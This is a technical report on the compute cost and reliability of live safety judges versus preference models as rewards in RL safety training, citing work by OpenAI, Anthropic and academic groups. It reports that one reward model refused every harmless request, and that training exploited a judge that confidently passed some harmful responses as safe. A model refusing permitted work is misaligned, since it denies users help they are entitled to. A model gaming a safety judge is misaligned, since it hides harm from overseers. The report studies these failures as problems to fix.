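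A policy revision may affect only some of the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, each comparison used one of 16 principles, so changing one principle would affect about 11,400 of the 182,831 labels on average. Changing a definition used throughout a policy could affect all of them. With a cached policy, the running example would need to use each full relabelling for at least 366 steps. Even with a live judge, some retraining is needed if the model has memorised the old policy, as in deliberative alignment.

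Training a preference model can also distort the written safety policy, even when the labels follow it correctly. When Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model with human safety labels, the resulting model refused every harmless request in their test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's dataset, but the team had to correct it and train again. A rule-based reward avoids this problem because it penalises refusals of harmless requests as soon as they appear.

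A preference model also outputs only a score, so if the score falls, the developer cannot tell which part of the policy the response broke. A live judge can cite the clause, though its explanation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. Some live judges give no explanation. The direct RLAIF judge returns only ratings, while a rule-based grader at least shows which statements it classified as true.

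Live judges need maintenance too, especially when another company supplies them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability of a yes-or-no answer. For harmful prompts, they asked Jev whether the response meaningfully helped to cause harm. After the supplier released a new version, the team rechecked 4,324 test items for $0.14 and found that the two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of items, depending on the dataset.

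On a human-labelled test, both versions confidently passed some harmful responses as safe, 30 of 267 for the older version and 29 for the newer one. When the reward was Jev's probability, the amount of harm it confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, though mostly more slowly than the harm it caught. When the probability was rounded to 0 or 1, the harm it confidently passed increased in both runs that tested this. A live judge can therefore stay up to date with the policy text and still make errors that training exploits.

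### Grading only the prompts that need it

Most requests to a general assistant have little to do with safety, so a developer can sort the prompts before RL and send only the relevant ones to the safety judge. If one prompt in ten is safety-relevant, the judge in the running example adds 3PT instead of 30PT, or 1PT instead of 10PT with caching. Sorting takes little compute because the prompts are much shorter than the rollouts and need sorting only once.

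OpenAI used this approach for its rule-based rewards and selected 6,700 safety-relevant conversations with the help of a moderation model. These included harmless requests that sounded dangerous, which the policy needed to learn not to refuse. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) sends harmful prompts to a moderation service for scoring and all others to a general reward model. This split also balanced safety and refusals better than a single preference reward for all prompts.

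Developers can also shorten the judge's input. In deliberative alignment, the policy text depends on the prompt's category. Some of OpenAI's later reward models receive only the final answer, not the reasoning. The table combines these savings, without caching, assuming that the relevant part of the policy takes 2,000 tokens and the final answer 500.

| What the judge grades | Tokens per graded rollout | Added to a 10PT step |
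|---|---|---|
| Every rollout, against the full policy | 15,000 | 30PT |
| Every rollout, against the relevant part | 7,000 | 14PT |
| Only the final answers, against the relevant part | 3,500 | 7PT |
| Final answers to safety-relevant prompts only | 3,500 | 0.7PT |

The live judge adds 0.7PT per step, less than a preference model that scores every complete rollout. Grading only selected prompts also makes it harder to justify training a preference model for safety alone. If both the judge and the preference model graded only a tenth of the rollouts, the preference model would need about 3,660 steps with caching, or 1,740 without, to save as much compute as its preparation used. It would need fewer steps if a smaller set of labelled pairs were enough for the narrower task.

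The savings depend on sorting the prompts correctly. In Mu and colleagues' data, automatic and human labels for the required type of response agreed 85–96% of the time, depending on the type. A dangerous request that the sorter mistakes for a harmless one gets no safety grade. This risk is greatest for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, so it makes sense to grade doubtful prompts for safety too, even if this takes more compute. A judge that reads only the final answer will also miss harmful material in the reasoning, which DeepSeek's safety reward model for R1 could score.

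### What developers disclose about 2025 and 2026

OpenAI continued to use written policies in the reward for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that builds on deliberative alignment. For each safety-related prompt and response, OpenAI queries two reward models, and each returns a score from 0 to 1. One measures how well the response follows the policy for its category, and the other measures how helpful it is. The reward is the product of the two:

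reward = safety × helpfulness

A detailed answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0 if its safety score is 0. A refusal that suggests useful alternatives might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. In a controlled comparison with refusal-based training, human reviewers found the new method's responses more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%. They rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for refusal-based training.

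OpenAI also revised its policy on illegal activity for this method, changing the test from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make harm materially easier. A preference model trained on labels from the old policy would have penalised many answers that the new policy allows. Yuan and colleagues say that the policy text is used in RL, but in describing the reward they do not specify whether the safety model is given the text with every response or learned it beforehand.

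Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and says it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible responses. The rankings resemble the comparisons in the 2022 method, but Anthropic does not say whether it trains a preference model on them or whether it also gives the constitution to a judge model during RL.

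The constitution has grown far beyond 16 short principles. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens. Without caching, a judge that read all of it for every rollout would add at least 80PT to each step of the running example, eight times the compute for the rest of the step. Frequent revisions would still be a reason to use a live judge. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that they expect the text to change in important ways.

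Recent work besides DeepSeek-V4 also uses live judges. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), GPT-4o supplies the safety reward, with different instructions for harmful and harmless prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a similar shift in AI feedback, from labelling preferences to grading with rubrics during RL.

Academic experiments show that a live safety judge can cost very little. The Jev runs scored 76,800 rollouts for $1.60 to $2.20 per run. With an added reward for helpfulness, the share of successful attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. At the same price per rollout, 1,000 steps of the running example would cost about $21 to $29, or more if the responses were longer. However, Jev answered short questions and did not apply a long policy.

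OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts give no comparable figures for their own models. They omit the size of the judge, the number of tokens it processes per response, the share of RL compute used for safety grading, and how often a policy revision leads to relabelling. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a live judge or a preference model takes less compute at the scale of GPT-5 or Claude.
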